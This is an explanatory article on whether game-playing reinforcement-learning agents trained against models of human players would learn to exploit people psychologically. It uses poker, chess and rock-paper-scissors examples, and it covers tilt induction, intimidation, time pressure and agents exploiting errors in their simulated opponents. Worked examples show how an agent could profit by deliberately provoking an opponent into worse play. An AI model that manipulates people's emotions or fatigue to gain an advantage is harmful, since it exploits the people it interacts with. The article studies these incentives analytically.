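# Would game-playing AI trained against accurate models of people learn psychological exploitation?

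## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Game-playing AI systems are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go and poker. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Many of the strongest agents since then have reached their level through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. During self-play, the agent never faces an opponent who is afraid of a large bet, angry about the last hand or down to ten seconds on the clock.

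People have oddities in their play that strong human players exploit. In *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games*, van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck (2005) distinguish two ways of outplaying someone: knowing more about the game, and knowing the opponent's oddities. They note that top grandmasters use both when preparing for a match. An AI trained through self-play learns only the first kind of knowledge.

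If training taught the second as well, by rewarding an agent only for winning against an opponent that behaves like a real person, which human weaknesses would the agent learn to use? Bad habits at the board are the obvious candidates. It is much less clear whether the agent would also learn to bluff, intimidate, provoke the opponent into angry play, or apply time pressure. A training opponent can resemble a person in most respects and still lack the one weakness that matters. Even when a weakness is real, using it can lose the agent more than it gains.

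### Reward, policy and the choice of opponent

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from rewards. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives the standard terms. The environment is in some state (in chess, the position on the board), the agent takes an action (a move), and a reward may follow. In chess and Go the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with nothing for the moves in between. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can name a single move or give every legal move a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as getting the highest expected sum of rewards. Training pushes the policy towards the one that achieves this.

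The reward is the same for every win, however it came about. The system gets +1 whether it wins through a beautiful combination or because its opponent lost his temper and blundered two moves later.

For a game-playing agent, the opponent is part of the environment, so the choice of training opponent determines which actions are rewarded. In self-play, that opponent keeps improving. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how the poker program Pluribus began by playing at random and improved by finding actions that did better against earlier versions of its own strategy, without using any human games. A trick that works only on a weak player tends to stop working in self-play, because the next copy has learned to counter it.

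A program that learns by imitation is trained to predict the moves people made in recorded games, not to win. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. Maia-2, a chess program of this kind, aims to match human play at a given level of skill, including the mistakes, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains. A program that predicts what a person would do next is called a human model. When an agent trains against a human model, the model serves as a human simulator, answering each of the agent's moves with one a person might plausibly make.

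### A player who likes rock

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple way to show what changes when the training opponent has human habits. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| Agent's throw | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
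| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Always throwing paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds. Mixing in other throws would lower the average. Always throwing paper is therefore the best response to this player, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy.

An equilibrium strategy is more cautious. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, it gives the best result that can be guaranteed against any opponent, so it requires no knowledge of who the opponent is. In rock-paper-scissors it means throwing each option a third of the time. Against the rock-lover this nets the average of the last column, which is 0, and it nets the same against everyone else.

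Self-play tends toward the second kind of strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, well-designed self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) attributes self-play's success in chess, Go and poker without human data to this convergence. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player in richer games does win against people, because their mistakes lose them points even if the opponent isn't looking for mistakes. But it doesn't win as much as it could. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) reports a head-to-head test in which CFR+, an algorithm that computes near-equilibrium strategies, took only 30% of the reward available from an exploitable opponent.

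The extra profit from a best response comes with a risk. If the rock-lover notices and switches to scissors, always-paper loses a full point every round. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) explains that a best response beats equilibrium play when the model of the opponent is accurate, but can lose even to that same opponent when it is not. Tuomas Sandholm cited this danger in Carnegie Mellon University's account of the poker program Libratus, which fixed weaknesses in its own strategy during a match instead of looking for its opponents' mistakes. One compromise is a restricted Nash response, in which the agent prepares for an opponent who follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays rationally. Setting *p* to 1 gives the pure best response, and lower values give up some profit for safety.

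An agent that trains only against a fixed human model is at the *p* = 1 end. It also solves an easier problem than a self-play agent does, at least in games with hidden information. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) explains that an agent exploiting a fixed opponent doesn't need to balance the probabilities of its own actions, because the opponent will never adapt to them.

Real people play more evenly than the rock-lover. In the experiment behind *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), participants chose each throw close to a third of the time, with a slight surplus of rock that may only reflect its place as the leftmost option on the screen. But a player can choose evenly and still be predictable. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a player who throws rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeats. Each throw makes up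 exactly a third of the total, yet anyone who remembers the last throw can win every round. An agent trained against a model of this player that tracks only counts would find nothing to exploit, while an agent trained against a model that also tracks the previous round could learn to win every time. The same issue comes up in harder forms with mood and the clock.

### Four tactics, by what each acts on

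*Bluffing* in card games works by influencing what an opponent believes about hidden cards. A player with a weak hand bets as if it were strong, and the opponent, who cannot see the hand, folds a better one. Bluffing is also possible without cards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for agents that interact, includes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a gullible opponent. The agent feints towards rock, the opponent prepares paper, and the agent then plays scissors.

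*Intimidation* acts on fear of loss or punishment. In poker it is easy to confuse with bluffing, because a single very large bet can both bluff and intimidate. A bluff works when the opponent folds because he now thinks the other hand is probably better, while intimidation works when his estimate of the cards hasn't changed but he folds because he can't stand the thought of losing that much.

*Tilt induction* acts on an opponent's mood across several hands or games. Tilt is a poker term for a spell of worse play caused by frustration or anger, often after a loss. The tactic makes sense only if the spell lasts, because the gain comes after the provocation, in hands that may be unrelated to it.

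*Time pressure* limits the opponent's thinking time. A chess player can reply instantly, so that the opponent can't think while the player's clock is running, or can choose a complicated position in the hope that the opponent will spend minutes on it. The position need not be good on its merits, as long as it leaves the opponent too little time for the next difficult decision.

### Exploiting errors and exploiting states

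*Psychological exploitation* means gains that depend on how people think or feel. Training might reward its two kinds quite differently.

Error exploitation means steering the game into situations where people choose badly, without changing their state of mind. The simplest case is always playing paper against someone who favors rock. The Lichess post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates this in chess. When the engine Leela starts a game with pieces missing, it steers into unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. The human opponent is no more tired or upset than before, but is less familiar with the position.

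State exploitation means acting to change the opponent's mood, fatigue, trust or remaining time, then profiting from the worse choices that follow. Suppose a human model gives the probability of each reply as *h*(*a* | *s*, *m*), where *a* is the reply, *s* is the situation in the game and *m* is the person's condition, including the time left on their clock. A player using error exploitation takes *m* as given and looks for an *s* where the replies are poor, while one using state exploitation gives something up to change *m*.

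Suppose the agent playing the rock-lover also has a button that deducts half a point from its score and makes the player throw rock every time for the next five rounds. Without the button, playing paper for five rounds earns 1.25 points on average. With it, the agent earns 5 points minus the half point, or 4.5. An agent rewarded only for points will learn to press the button. If the player had started throwing only rock without the agent causing it, and the agent had just played paper while the run lasted, that would be error exploitation, even though the player was in a bad state at the time.

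Neither kind of exploitation, as defined here, requires the agent to intend anything or to represent emotions as such. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when reward tends to follow them. Training only has to store that pressing the button and then playing paper scores well, even if an onlooker might call the button an insult and the five rounds of rock a sulk. Similarly, a network can come to favour the pawn structures without containing anything that corresponds to "people find this confusing". Some agent might turn out to track its opponents' frustration internally, but a winning record could not establish that without evidence about the network itself.

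Bluffing is hard to place in this division. It changes what the opponent believes, but that sort of inference is part of poker, and a bluff can work against an opponent with no feelings and no bad habits. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, call bluffing a necessary feature of any competitive poker strategy. It seems right to count a bluff as psychological exploitation only to the extent that it takes advantage of something peculiar to people. If people fold too often and an agent responds by bluffing more than the equilibrium strategy would, it is exploiting their error.

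### Why the question arises now

The best-known agents offer little direct evidence, because they trained without human opponents. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from only the rules and self-play. Libratus and Pluribus used no human data either, yet these agents still beat people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests a reason. In a zero-sum game, a human mistake can only raise the other side's score, so an agent that has never met a person isn't worse off when people play in ways it didn't expect.

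Models of human play have become accurate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a model trained on fast online chess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Given a position, the moves leading up to it and both players' ratings, it correctly predicts the person's move 57.1% of the time, against 52.0% for Maia-2. Many positions offer several reasonable moves, which makes the person's choice hard to predict. According to *Matilda* (2026), the Go program KataGo has a similar network that imitates human play.

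Outside board games, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from people playing 2,416 two-player games with two options per player. They scored theories on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data. Equilibrium play scored 24%, while a model of people who reason one step ahead, make noisy choices and dislike risk scored 82%. Human play therefore has a lot of regularity that equilibrium play doesn't capture and that a learning agent could find.

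Some agents have already trained against such models. For example, the versions of Leela that play with missing pieces trained against Maia networks. It is less clear whether these agents could have learned all four tactics. The models built by Monroe and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues both predict people well, but their data lack the conditions in which panic over the clock or a grudge would show. Monroe and colleagues discarded the moves that players made after their clocks first fell below 30 seconds, because those moves are noisier. Zhu and colleagues gave participants no feedback between games and matched them with a new partner each time, so participants had no previous loss to be angry about.

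## What training against a model of a person rewards

An agent that trains against a human model cannot discover a human weakness that the model lacks, so gaps in the data used to fit the model matter a great deal. Researchers collect records of people playing and fit a human model, *h*(action | history), which gives the probability of each action a person might take next, given everything that has happened so far. They then freeze the model so that it stops learning, and have it respond to the agent's moves in the game. Finally, they train the agent with reinforcement learning until its average reward stops rising.

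The formula in the previous section had the person's condition, *m*, as an input. Records of real card games don't include players' moods, so a model fitted to them has to use the history of play instead. A string of lost hands followed by some reckless raises can stand in for anger, if the history goes back far enough to include them.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* used this procedure in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks deliver soup. For each kitchen layout, the researchers recorded about 16 sequences of two people playing together, trained a clone to imitate the players, and treated the clone's choices as part of the game's dynamics. The agents did best when they began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone. Unlike people, the clones sometimes got stuck repeating the same action forever, such as walking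 into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone take a random action.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what happens after each of the agent's actions. Under this description, the learning algorithm does not distinguish psychological exploitation, such as insulting a poker player so that they bet wildly, from pushing a door to open it.

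The agent's goal is still the highest expected total reward, which for a policy π is

*J*(π) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ],

where the agent's actions come from π, the person's actions come from *h*, and *n* is the number of steps in a training episode. The policy that maximises *J* is the best response to *h*. Nothing in the formula refers to a real person.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses the winnings of the best response to an opponent as an upper limit, since no other policy can win more from that opponent. Against a poker player who folds every hand, the limit is one big blind (a standard unit of stakes) per hand. The agent reaches it by betting every time and taking the starting pot.

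### Four conditions for learning to change someone's state

Suppose an action annoys the opponent but costs the agent some reward now. Let *c* be that cost and *q* the probability that the action puts the person into a worse state. Let *g* be the extra reward per hand while the state lasts, and *L* the average number of hands before it wears off or the training episode ends. On average, the action changes the agent's total reward by

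*q* × *g* × *L* − *c*.

Training favours the action only when this is positive. That requires four things:

1. The agent has an action that changes the person's state. A chess agent that can only output moves can't insult anyone, and if its moves always take the same amount of time, it can't vary its pace to unsettle them either.
2. The human model represents the change. Training uses the model's value of *q*. If the model leaves the effect out, *q* is zero however irritable real people are.
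3. The changed state makes the person's later choices worse. Some people might play more carefully when angry, which would make *g* negative.
4. The reward horizon is long enough to recover the cost. If the episode ends right after the provocation, *L* is zero.

A real program can meet some of these conditions and miss others. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The program models the person as having a hidden level of reasoning, roughly the number of steps of "she thinks that I think" behind each choice. This level can shift between rounds, with probabilities that depend on whether the person has just won or lost. The program estimated these probabilities during play and beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

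The program's choices help decide who wins each round, so they also affect how the person will reason in the next one. But the program looks only one round ahead, so it would never lose a round on purpose, even if the person became so predictable after a win that losing one might help the program win more rounds overall.

Other human models have no memory. *Q-OIL* (2026) discusses robots that learn from a person who takes over when something goes wrong. One earlier simulator of such a person bases takeovers only on how bad the robot's current action is. In a pilot study, eight people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over when its progress seemed slow, which they had to judge over a stretch of time. A robot trained with the simulator could learn to avoid single bad actions, but it couldn't learn anything about wearing out someone's patience.

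### A worked example with tilt

This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions work together. An agent plays poker against one person for many hands. Ordinary play earns it 1 per hand when the person is calm and 1.5 when the person is on tilt. The agent can also provoke the person, for example by making a silly bet and showing a bluff. Provoking earns 0 on that hand and causes tilt with probability 0.5, so it takes two hands on average to succeed. The tilt begins on the next hand and lasts *T* hands on average.

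Suppose the agent provokes whenever the person is calm and plays normally while the tilt lasts. An average cycle has 2 hands that earn nothing and *T* hands that earn 1.5, so the agent earns

1.5*T* / (2 + *T*)

a hand. Ordinary play against a calm person earns 1, so provoking pays only if *T* is greater than 4.

| Average length of tilt, in hands | Earnings per hand from provoking | Compared with ordinary play |
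|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | worse |
| 4 | 1.00 | equal |
| 5 | 1.07 | better |
| 10 | 1.25 | better |
| 20 | 1.36 | better |

The earlier formula gives the same answer for a single provocation. The cost *c* is 1, and the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × *T*, which exceeds 1 only when *T* exceeds 4. With these numbers, provocation is worthwhile only if tilt exists, which itself needs evidence, and lasts more than four hands. An agent trained on a model with three-hand tilt would learn not to provoke people.

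If the human model instead has no memory, it plays each hand using only that hand's cards and bets. If its training records included some tilted play, the model may play a little worse than a calm person would, because it has averaged calm and tilted hands together. The agent can profit from that weaker play. But provocation no longer affects the next hand, so the agent loses 1 by provoking the model and gains nothing, and training removes the behavior.

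Training on episodes of one hand also removes the incentive to provoke, even if the human model has a perfect memory, because the agent never receives the later rewards. Longer episodes can still be too short. If *T* = 5 and the tilt has a one in five chance of ending after each hand, a provocation yields a net gain only if at least eight more hands follow. An agent trained on five-hand sessions would never provoke, but the same agent might learn to if the sessions lasted fifty hands.

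Researchers also often discount future rewards, multiplying a reward *k* hands away by γ*ᵏ*, where γ is a number just below 1. In this example, provoking increases the total discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.952 per hand. A designer who set γ to 0.95 for unrelated reasons would unknowingly remove the incentive to provoke.

Finally, suppose the agent learns the tactic with *T* = 5 and then faces a real person who never tilts. Because the person stays calm, the agent keeps provoking them and earns 0 a hand for the whole session, where ordinary play would have earned 1. Under the human model, ten failures in a row have only a 1 in 1,024 chance, so they are strong evidence that the model doesn't fit this person. But the agent has never been rewarded for noticing. If one opponent in ten were like this, the agent would average about 0.96 a hand across all its opponents, less than the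 1 it would earn by never provoking anyone. Training against more varied opponents would probably teach it to give up after one or two tries.

### What "accurate" leaves open

A model in which the person never tilts is wrong, but the usual accuracy scores would hardly show it. The chess model Maia-3's score, for instance, is an average over positions from games between people. If players are rarely provoked in those games, a model can be wrong every time they are and still score almost as well. So a model can predict people well in their usual situations and still be badly wrong in the ones a reward-seeking agent would steer towards.

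Training makes this worse, because it selects for errors that favour the agent. In a simple example, ordinary play earns 1 unit a hand, and the model gets this right. There are also twenty ways to bet that almost nobody uses, so the model has little data on them. Each really earns 0.9, but the model's estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. About ten of them will therefore look as if they earn 1.2. The agent picks one of these and earns 0.9 against real people. The model's errors cancel out on average, but that doesn't help, because the agent never picks the options that look worse than they are.

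Some researchers therefore measure prediction separately from usefulness. *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* (Borghetti, 2008) introduces a measure of how well a poker program's opponent model predicts, independent of how well the program plays. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (Kolumbus and Noti, 2019) calculates what it calls a model's economic value, which is the amount a player would earn by giving the best reply to the model's prediction in each round. One network predicted 79.5% of people's choices correctly, and a player using its predictions this way would have earned 87.5% of the best possible payoff.

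Economic value is closer to what matters for training, but Kolumbus and Noti calculated it against choices that people had already made in recorded games. If some of those players were on tilt, a model that predicted their choices well would score higher. But the recordings don't show how players would have reacted to moves that nobody made, so the measure can't test the model's predictions of how people would respond to a new provocation.

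Results from robotics suggest that better prediction does not always make a better simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) made 18 copies of a published neural network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot, and gave each a little extra training on new physics data. All 18 predicted the motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But when Singh trained walking controllers inside them, 13 of the 18 produced failing policies.

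Singh also found that short-range accuracy can hide long-range errors. Removing 30% of a network's weights kept 90% of its predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead. These results come from a single simulated robot and may not apply to people. But a model of tilt also has to stay accurate over many hands, and a score for predicting the next action doesn't measure that.

Chat assistants provide more direct evidence about simulated people. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against several simulated users and had other language models score the conversations. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards from that simulated user. But in a study with 283 participants, it won only 50.6% of comparisons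 with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58.1%.

The assistants from role-play training also did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with the simulator based on real messages. Testing an agent against a second human model, kept out of training, can therefore show early on that the agent has learned the quirks of the first. This test won't help if both models have the same gap, as they might if neither set of records contained any provoked players.

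A fuller check would test how the simulated person reacts to an agent that behaves differently from the one in the records. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people working with coding agents, scores simulated users on how closely they match the replies in recorded sessions, and separately on whether they respond differently when a more proactive agent replaces the original. The equivalent for poker would be to have the trained agent play real people and check whether the human model had predicted their responses.

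### Preparing for a model that is partly wrong

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured how much a player can lose by relying on a wrong model of an opponent. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, and counted winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. They built models of seven poker programs by watching them play, typically for five million hands each, and calculated an approximate best response to each model.

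The best response to a weak program called A60 beat it by 2,170 a hand but lost to each of the other programs. Even a small difference between the model and the opponent reduced the winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat S1239 by 106 a hand, while the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75.

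Their alternative is the restricted Nash response, the compromise mentioned earlier. Suppose a rival has updated a poker program, and about 75% of hands will probably go as they did before. The agent then sets *p*, its confidence in the old model, to 0.75. A hidden, weighted coin flip before each hand decides whether the opponent follows the model or plays whatever hurts the agent most, so the agent needs one strategy that copes with both. It maximises

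*p* × (winnings against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (winnings against the most damaging opponent).

The following results compare strategies aimed at A60 with an equilibrium strategy. Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that the restricted Nash response would lose only about 100 a hand to the most damaging opponent.

| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Worst result against another program |
|---|---|---|
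| Best response | 2,170 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response | 582 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 0 |

The restricted Nash response gave up most of the profit from A60, but it still won six times as much as near-equilibrium play and lost little to anyone else. The tradeoff was better with less extreme opponents, where lowering *p* slightly below 1 removed much of the agent's vulnerability and only slightly reduced its winnings against the model.

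This kind of caution would also discourage provocation. With *T* = 5, a single provocation in the tilt example loses 1 and gains 1.25 on average. If the person behaves like the model only with probability *p*, and otherwise never tilts, the expected gain falls to 1.25*p*, so provoking once loses on average when *p* is below 0.8, ignoring what the agent might learn about the person by trying. But the published method couldn't have found tilt, because it treats each hand as a separate game, so nothing in one hand can affect the opponent's mood in the next.

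Using a single value of *p* also assumes the model is equally reliable everywhere. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed the problem with this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. They modelled a program called Orange from a million observed games and calculated restricted Nash responses with different values of *p*. As *p* rose, the strategies won more against the model but began to do markedly worse against Orange itself.

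The source of the records also mattered. Games in which Orange played against itself were useless for modeling it because Orange avoided many situations, and the researchers had to fill those gaps with a default rule of always calling. Games against Probe, a simple program that never folds and otherwise calls or raises at random, gave a much better model because they forced Orange into more situations.

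Records of people playing one another are probably more like Orange's games against itself, because they cover what people normally do to each other. If few players in the records try hard to upset their opponents, a model of how people react to such attempts will mostly be guesswork.

Johanson and Bowling solved this by setting the confidence separately for each situation, according to how often they had observed the opponent there. Where they had no observations, they set the confidence to zero, so the agent had to assume that the opponent would play to beat it. An agent built this way would provoke people only if its records showed that provocation worked. Some Diplomacy agents are penalized for straying from human-like play, which has a similar effect.

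Whether more experience with an opponent makes an agent's model accurate depends on which strategies the agent can consider. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) studied Bayesian Best Response, a method that starts with a short list of possible opponent strategies, gives more weight to those that fit the opponent's play, and responds to the weighted mixture. He proved that the method's model may never approach the opponent's true strategy, even if the opponent never changes strategy and the game goes on forever.

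One of his examples is a rock-paper-scissors player who throws each option a third of the time. The list contains three strategies, here as the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors:

- 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5

An equal mixture of the three would describe the player perfectly. But the first fits the results slightly better than the other two, so over many rounds its weight rises towards 1. The agent ends up throwing scissors every time, expecting to win 0.2 a round but actually winning nothing.

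Ganzfried's own method searches the whole range of strategies, and its model of the opponent converges to the true one under certain assumptions, including that every situation keeps coming up. The agent may never learn what the opponent would do in situations that its own play prevents.

A method that fails to converge can still earn close to the maximum. Ganzfried tested the methods on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against 100 randomly generated opponents. After 3,000 hands, Bayesian Best Response was earning 0.557 a hand and his method 0.573, while an agent that knew the opponent's strategy exactly would have earned 0.576. Larger games leave more room for serious mistakes. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker agent that adapts to its opponent, which improved its results against 8 of 12 test opponents. But against one opponent who called too often, it did substantially worse than near-equilibrium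 play would have. It seems to have bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

All of Ganzfried's opponents had fixed strategies. A person who tilts changes strategy, which makes the same difficulty worse. If the agent can consider only the strategies of people with stable moods, no amount of evidence will lead it to a model of someone who gets angry and calms down again.

### The removal test

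Seeing an agent provoke people, or appear to, doesn't establish why training favoured that tactic. A researcher can find out with a removal test, first training an agent against the full human model and measuring how often it uses the tactic. The researcher then removes one feature from the model, such as tilt, retrains the agent from scratch with everything else unchanged, and measures again. If the tactic disappears, it depended on that feature. Reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, so each version needs several runs.

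Suh and colleagues' experiment had this kind of control. The starting language model, judges and training algorithm were the same for every assistant, and only the simulated user differed.

Removing tilt from the model entirely also makes it a stronger player, and the agent might change its play for that reason alone. A better comparison keeps the spells of tilt but starts them at random, as often as before, whatever the agent does. In the worked example, the agent could still earn 1.5 a hand whenever the person was on tilt, but it would gain nothing by provoking them. If the retrained agent stops provoking and still plays differently against a tilted opponent, then the original agent was causing tilt as well as profiting from it. In the terms of this reference, the original agent used state exploitation, and the retrained agent uses only error exploitation.

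Removing tilt is easy when someone has written it into the model as a separate rule. A neural network trained on game records has no such rule to remove. A researcher could hide earlier hands from the network, but that would also remove the effects of anything else people carry from one hand to the next, such as what they have learned about the agent's style. If a tactic then disappeared, it might have depended on tilt or on any of these other things.

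The test examines only the agent and the model it trained against. The provoker that earns nothing from a real person would pass easily, because its provocations depend on tilt in the model. Finding out whether the tactic works on people requires a separate experiment with people.

An agent may also keep using a tactic in the test because the tactic has more than one use. For example, it might go on making huge bets after a researcher removes tilt and fear of loss from the human model, because the bets also work as bluffs. Poker agents that learned by self-play are an extreme case, since their training opponents had no human moods or fears to remove.

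## Bluffing and very large bets in poker agents that never modelled people

Poker programs that have only ever played copies of themselves bluff often and well, even though bluffing seems to depend on reading people. Some also make bets so large that professionals have spent minutes deciding how to respond. The arithmetic of a single betting decision explains why bluffing is profitable, and much of why very large bets are, without assuming anything about opponents' psychology.

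### Why a player with nothing should bet

In a simple example, two players are in the last round of betting, with an amount *P* in the pot. The bettor has either the best possible hand or a worthless one. The caller's hand beats the worthless hand and loses to the best one. The bettor can bet an amount *b*, or bet nothing and compare cards. The caller can match a bet or fold and give up the pot.

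A bettor who bets only with the best hand gets nowhere, because the caller learns to fold every time, as Brown and Sandholm point out in their paper on Pluribus. Bluffs give the caller a reason to call. Suppose a fraction *f* of the bets are bluffs. Calling wins *P* + *b* against a bluff and loses *b* against the best hand, so on average it gains

*f*(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *f*)*b*.

This is zero when *f* = *b*/(*P* + 2*b*). If the fraction of bluffs is lower than that, the caller should always fold, and if it is higher, the caller should always call. At that fraction, calling and folding are worth the same, so the caller cannot reduce the bettor's winnings.

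If the caller folds with probability *F*, a bluff of *b* into a pot of *P* wins an average of *FP* − (1 − *F*)*b*. This is zero when *F* = *b*/(*P* + *b*). If the caller folds more often than that, bluffs of that size are profitable on average.

Under the formulas, a third of pot-sized bets are bluffs, and the caller folds half the time. For a bet of 20,000 into a pot of 200, 49.8% of bets are bluffs, and the caller folds 99% of the time. Folding that often is correct play, though an observer might mistake it for fear.

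### Why a larger bet can earn more

The results below assume that the bettor has the best hand a quarter of the time, the pot is 200, and both players follow the formulas.

| Bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often the caller folds | Bettor's average winnings per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 |
| 100 | 25% | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| 200 | 33.3% | 50% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 45.5% | 83.3% | 91.7 |
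| 20,000 | 49.8% | 99.0% | 99.5 |

The bluffs break even on average, so all the profit comes from the best hand. That hand wins the 200 already in the pot, plus the bet whenever the caller calls. Larger bets are called less often but still win more on average. A pot-sized bet is called half the time and adds an average of 100, while a bet of 20,000 is called once in 101 times and adds an average of 198. The extra can never exceed the pot, so a bet of 1,000 already gets most of the benefit.

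This depends on the bettor's good hand being unbeatable. If the caller has a better hand one time in a hundred, a 20,000 bet loses an average of 200 to those hands, which cancels the extra 198. An overbet (a bet larger than the pot) therefore suits situations where the bettor can hold the very best hands and the caller almost never can.

Now suppose fear makes the caller fold to pot-sized bets 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each bluff then earns 40 on average, but the best hand gets fewer calls, so a bettor who keeps to the one-in-three ratio still averages exactly 75. To profit from the fear, the bettor has to bluff more often, and bluffing with every weak hand raises the average to 100. The extra 25 comes from error exploitation, which requires knowing that this caller folds too much. It is also risky, because the same bettor would lose an average of 50 a hand against a caller who never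 folds.

Callers in real poker hold hands of many strengths. A frightened player may fold hands that are clearly worth a call. An equilibrium player profits from these mistakes, but it would have made the same bets against a fearless opponent.

### How regret minimisation produces a bluff

Poker programs can arrive at these ratios through counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that keeps a running total of missed gains. In their paper on Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm describe one version, which repeats these steps many times:

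1. The program plays out a hand against copies of itself. At the start, every copy acts at random.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and works out what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows every copy's strategy.
3. For each alternative, it adds the difference between that figure and what the player did earn to a running total, called the regret for that action.
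4. When the player next reaches the same decision, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

Suppose the program throws rock against paper in rock-paper-scissors and loses a point. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a point, so the regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a common version of the rule, the program throws scissors with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third in the next round. The strategy keeps changing, but in two-player zero-sum games its average over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium.

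Bluffing can develop in the same way. If the copies fold to pot-sized bets 70% of the time early in training, a bluff into a pot of 200 earns 80 on average, so the regret for bluffing grows and bluffs become more common. Once bluffs make up more than a third of the bets, calling earns more than folding, so the copies call more and bluffs start to lose money. In the simple game above, on average, about one third of bets end up being bluffs and about half of bets are called.

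### What Cepheus and Libratus learned

Cepheus, a University of Alberta program, used a faster variant called CFR+ in 2015 to solve two-player limit hold'em almost perfectly. That game has about 10¹³ decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm. How close Cepheus came to perfect play is measured against the worst possible opponent, so the result doesn't rest on a match against people. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, so Cepheus could bluff but could not overbet.

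No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, and the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. To make this manageable, Libratus first solved a smaller version with a limited set of bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together in the later rounds. During play, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached. The researchers based the bet sizes in the smaller version loosely on those used by earlier poker programs, and most were simple fractions or multiples of the pot.

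Self-play could therefore find a use for enormous bets only if the menu of bet sizes included them, which it did. In an online question session, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said the sizes ranged from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, with extreme sizes available in situations where people would never have used them.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards to two pairs of players with the sides swapped. Brown and Sandholm report that Libratus beat all four players individually and won by 0.147 big blinds per hand overall, or about $14.70 with a big blind of $100. Treating the hands as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.0002.

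Human play did influence Libratus during the match. Each night, the program looked at which bet sizes the professionals had used most in the first betting round, and how far each was from the nearest size already in its plan. It chose about three, computed a strategy for responding to each, and added the finished strategies in the morning. Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its plan, but filled those gaps with equilibrium play. Brown and Sandholm say the repairs work against any opponent.

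The one partial exception was that some of the overnight calculations assumed the opponent would always use the new bet size. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this is riskier and could count as exploitative. Libratus used these results only if the opponent did bet that size most of the time.

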